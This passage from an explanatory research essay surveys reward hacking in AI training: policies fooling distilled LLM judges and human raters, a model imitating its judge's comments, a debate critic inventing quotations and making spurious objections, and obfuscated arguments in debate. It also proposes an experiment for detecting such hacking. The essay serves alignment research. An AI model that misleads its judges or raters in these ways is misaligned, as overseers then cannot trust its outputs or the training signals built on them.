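| Questions answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right answers, as a share of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Nearly all the lost accuracy comes from missing answers. The model may have learned not to give an answer, since answering earned no reward. It may also have reached the token limit before it could answer. The instructions asked for the answer on the last line and responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so the limit must often have cut off the text before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk called the behaviour strategic in an earlier abstract, but their revised paper leaves both explanations open.

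The rise to 65.7% is weak evidence that the model could still reason about law, because it rests on about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, the trained model gave only five answers, one of them right. The experiment was also a single run with one model. Whichever explanation is right, the formula rewarded a text equally with or without a verdict.

Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score to detect responses that merely look lawyerly. After training, almost every response, right or wrong, scored close to the maximum, because the score depended mostly on length, which the reward was already increasing. A measure meant to detect reward hacking is therefore of little use if it relies on the same features as the reward.

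### Judges that agreed with their reference

A judge model that reads the whole answer should be harder to exploit than a formula. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests, such as essays and advice, which have no answer key. They treated the scores of a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, as correct, on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on these scores, trained policies against the smaller judges, and then had the reference judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests. If the small judge's scores rise while the reference judge's scores fall, the policy is hacking the small judge.

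The small judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on up to about 164,000 scored answers. Some gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, which most of them learned by copying the reference judge's reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the reference judge's:

reward = 1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)² / 81

Here *s* is the reference judge's score and *ŝ* is the small judge's, so a small judge that is off by 3 gets 0.89. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The table shows how closely some of the small judges agreed with the reference judge on a test set (100 is complete agreement) and what happened to the policies.

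| Small judge | Agreement | Policies, according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-8B, short copied reasoning | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-4B, long copied reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
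| Qwen3-8B, long copied reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on the test set did not predict whether policies would hack it. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did, yet the policies hacked it. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the hacking and let the policies reach a higher peak, but none prevented it. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy did not prevent it either. Rubrics written by the reference judge raised an untrained judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but policies still hacked the trained judge that used them.

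Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one policy and found that it had learned to write outputs that misled both the small judge and the reference judge, rather than to answer better. Before that, long copied reasoning had seemed to solve the problem, with the policies' scores rising slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then jumping. The researchers changed the reference judge's instructions several times but could not make it detect the misleading outputs.

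The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, beat the benchmark's comparison model about 90% of the time in creative writing and ranked above several much stronger models. Anyone who saw only the two judges' scores, and not the answers, would have thought the training had succeeded.

A likely reason is that small judges that copy the reference judge's reasoning also copy its blind spots. If so, a policy that learns to exploit the small judge can exploit the reference judge too. If someone distilled a judge of philosophical arguments from Claude Opus 4.8 and trained a policy against it, a high rating from Opus 4.8 would then be weak evidence that the policy had improved, and experts would have to read the policy's arguments themselves.

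### Do models learn to mislead people?

People may notice tricks that fool a model, but a policy can exploit human judges' weaknesses too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and others, 2024) reported experiments on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human approval. On questions about long stories and on programming problems, RLHF made models better at convincing people that an answer was right without making the answers right more often.

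In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that the experiments had serious faults. For the questions about stories, the reward model received the question, two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could judge only how plausible the argument sounded. The policy received only the beginning of the story, which, according to GPT-4o, was too little to determine the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment, the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

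Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. In a control test, they removed the information again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the hacking did not return. This result does not support their claim that the missing information was the sole cause of the original hacking. The missing information seems to explain why the policy learned so little, but whether it hacked seems to have depended on the choice of model or the instructions. They did not repeat the test with human raters or rerun the programming experiment.

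Wen and others replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters do not have time to check long texts either. Neither side denies that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues accept that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users, but they dispute how strong the effect is in ordinary training with paid raters.

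LMCA's experts are much better placed to judge than a reward model that doesn't see the story, because they read both the critique and the position it addresses. But when an empirical claim is hard to check, they may guess whether it is true. A policy trained on their ratings could get more reward by inventing plausible statistics that take an hour to check.

### An opponent who points out flaws

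*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements, after which a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. The idea is that a judge who would overlook a flaw may recognise it when somebody points it out. For example, Claude Opus 4 rated the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0.9. An opponent could have objected that a person who denies all moral duties can still accept that Aunt Dahlia believes in one. Opus 4 would then have had to consider only that case, without having to think of it itself.

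Without an opponent, the policy is not penalized for a mistake that the judge misses. Rewarding an opponent for getting the answer rejected gives it an incentive to look for such mistakes.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model against a judge. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's judgements as the reward. The model being trained, called the policy, was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. They used competition mathematics problems to measure how often the policy was right, but kept the known answers out of the debate training. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy initially solved slightly fewer, but soon overtook the judge.

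Each debate had three steps:

1. Alice, a role played by the policy, writes a solution.
2. Bob, a role played by the same model with different instructions, writes a critique of the solution.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times. If it sides with Alice six times, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

Training improves the model in both roles, but afterwards developers use only Alice's solutions. The table compares debate with two kinds of training that have no opponent.

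| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy | With more training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| The judge, after a debate | 74.7% | Stays roughly level |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Stays roughly level |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45). This gain of two percentage points is small. The difference after the peak matters more, because on a conceptual question developers can't measure accuracy to decide when to stop training, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

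When the judge worked alone, its verdicts grew less accurate while Alice's reward kept rising. Among other tricks, Alice learned to add comments that looked like the judge's own, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debates, the judge's accuracy stayed stable for much longer, and Alice did not develop the same tricks.

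Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its extended reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words. Bob's critique still helped, and letting Alice reply helped further. With her reply, the policy became nearly as accurate as it had with the stronger judge without a reply.

### Where debate fell short

Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Accuracy then collapsed, according to a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton that is also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle mistake.

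Even with the limits, Bob often used capitals and bold text or quibbled about the wording of a problem. Against the weakened judge, Bob also invented quotations. In some runs the instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but this didn't change what Bob learned, because Bob earned a reward only when the judge rejected Alice's answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer, who should make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. They can accept some dishonesty from Bob because only Alice's solutions matter, but they admit that Bob fell short of this ideal.

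Other results show that debate does not always help. Kenton and colleagues describe work by Wells and others in the same year, also on mathematics, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. The set-up differed in using easier problems, most of which the policy could already solve before training. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and others to weaken the policy artificially by limiting the length of its reasoning. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied debate without training. Their results fit the hypothesis that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If that hypothesis is right, a critic that knows no more than the judge about person-affecting views would add little to a debate about IVF and deafness.

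Kenton and colleagues leave questions without checkable answers to future work. They expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible reasoning on such questions. Alice can defend a correct solution in mathematics by making each calculation explicit, but in ethics Bob can nearly always find some intuition that conflicts with her conclusion, and the judge has to decide how much it matters.

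LMCA could help here because each of its items contains a position and a critique of it, which is half of a debate. Training a judge on the experts' ratings would give it practice at recognising spurious objections, which the Gemini judge was bad at. This training would not prepare the judge for critiques that a policy had optimised to deceive it, but developers could collect such critiques from a first round of debates, have experts rate them, and train the judge again.

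### Flaws that nobody can locate

An opponent can only point out a flaw that it can find. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, so it must contain a mistake, but neither knows where.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example of an obfuscated argument uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has smaller prime factors without revealing what they are. To deny this, a dishonest debater could choose a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't reliably say which, because anyone who could do so for any X could use that ability to find the factors, which is far too hard. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to reject this particular trick. They are more worried about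 obfuscated arguments that look like ordinary ones.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, there is a 98% chance that all 20 are correct. In a sound argument of the same length, all 20 would be correct, so the check hardly helps the judge tell the two arguments apart. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about the sound argument.

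Barnes and Christiano came across the problem in debates between people about physics. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every question they were studying. They give examples from a structured format, in which debaters divide a question into smaller ones, and from free discussion. They are less sure how much the trick adds in free discussion, where a dishonest debater can also be vague or change the subject.

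Anselm's ontological argument for the existence of God is a similar case from philosophy. Many readers feel sure that it fails before they can say which step is wrong. A critique that only expressed this confidence would get a low rating for strength under LMCA's rubric. That is reasonable for a single critique, but a policy trained on the ratings could learn that a bad argument is safe if it is complicated enough.

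One reply is to require the whole argument, with every step written out so that a person could check it. An honest debater can then win without too much work, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument may be far too long to produce.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different response. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

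Suppose an argument holds only if 100 subclaims are all true, but exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 99%. If the prover claims that one of these probabilities is too low, the subclaim it picks will be true 99% of the time, as the estimator predicted, so the prover gains nothing on average, and the estimator can win without finding the flaw.

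Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only with a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

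Many honest arguments are unstable. If a conclusion requires 100 independent subclaims, it is about 90% likely when each subclaim is 99.9% likely (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), but only 37% likely when each is 99% likely. The prover would have to show that the estimator was wrong by less than one percentage point on each subclaim. An argument with five independent lines of support, each sufficient alone, is much more stable. If each line has a 50% chance of being right, the conclusion is 97% likely, and if each has a 45% chance, it is still 95% likely.

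The method therefore rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones. This seems right for deciding whether an AI system is safe to release, where people should be suspicious of an argument that works only if a hundred uncertain judgements are all almost perfect. It could be a bad way to train a philosopher, because it would discourage long chains of reasoning even when every step is correct. The theorems assume that human judgement can settle the smallest subclaims, but the experts who rated LMCA still disagreed about some short critiques after hours of discussion.

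### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to train a policy to write critiques, with its reward coming from a judge trained on LMCA. The researchers who fine-tuned such a judge left this step to later work. Experts should rate the policy's new critiques at regular intervals during training, and continue well after the policy seems to have improved, because Kenton and colleagues' policy improved before it got worse. If the judge's ratings keep rising while the experts' ratings level off or fall, the policy is hacking the judge.

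Experts could do this in about 67 hours, rating 50 critiques from each of eight stages of training at ten minutes each. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average at each stage would have a margin of error of about 0.08, small enough to detect a large decline. The experts should see the critiques in random order, mixed with human-written ones, without knowing which stage each came from. Some of the raters should have had no part in the original ratings, so that the results measure more than whether the policy has learned to write critiques Emery Cooper likes.

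The researchers should also calculate the judge's ranking error on each new batch, because a judge that ranks the newest critiques almost at random is no longer useful for training, even if it still ranks old ones well.

Even the experts' ratings could be too high if the policy learned to write weak critiques that seem strong in a ten-minute review. To test for this, other experts could spend several hours on a small sample of critiques, checking the factual claims and reading the relevant literature. If their ratings fell increasingly below the ten-minute ratings during training, the policy would be learning to mislead people as well as the judge.

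Comparisons with other policies would show where any improvement came from. The researchers could train one policy against the version of Qwen that had not been fine-tuned on expert ratings, to measure what the ratings add. They could train another with an opponent that attacks its critiques. They could also have the original policy, without further training, write several critiques of each position and use the judge to choose the best. If this worked as well as reinforcement learning, developers could use the judge without giving a policy the chance to learn the judge's weaknesses.
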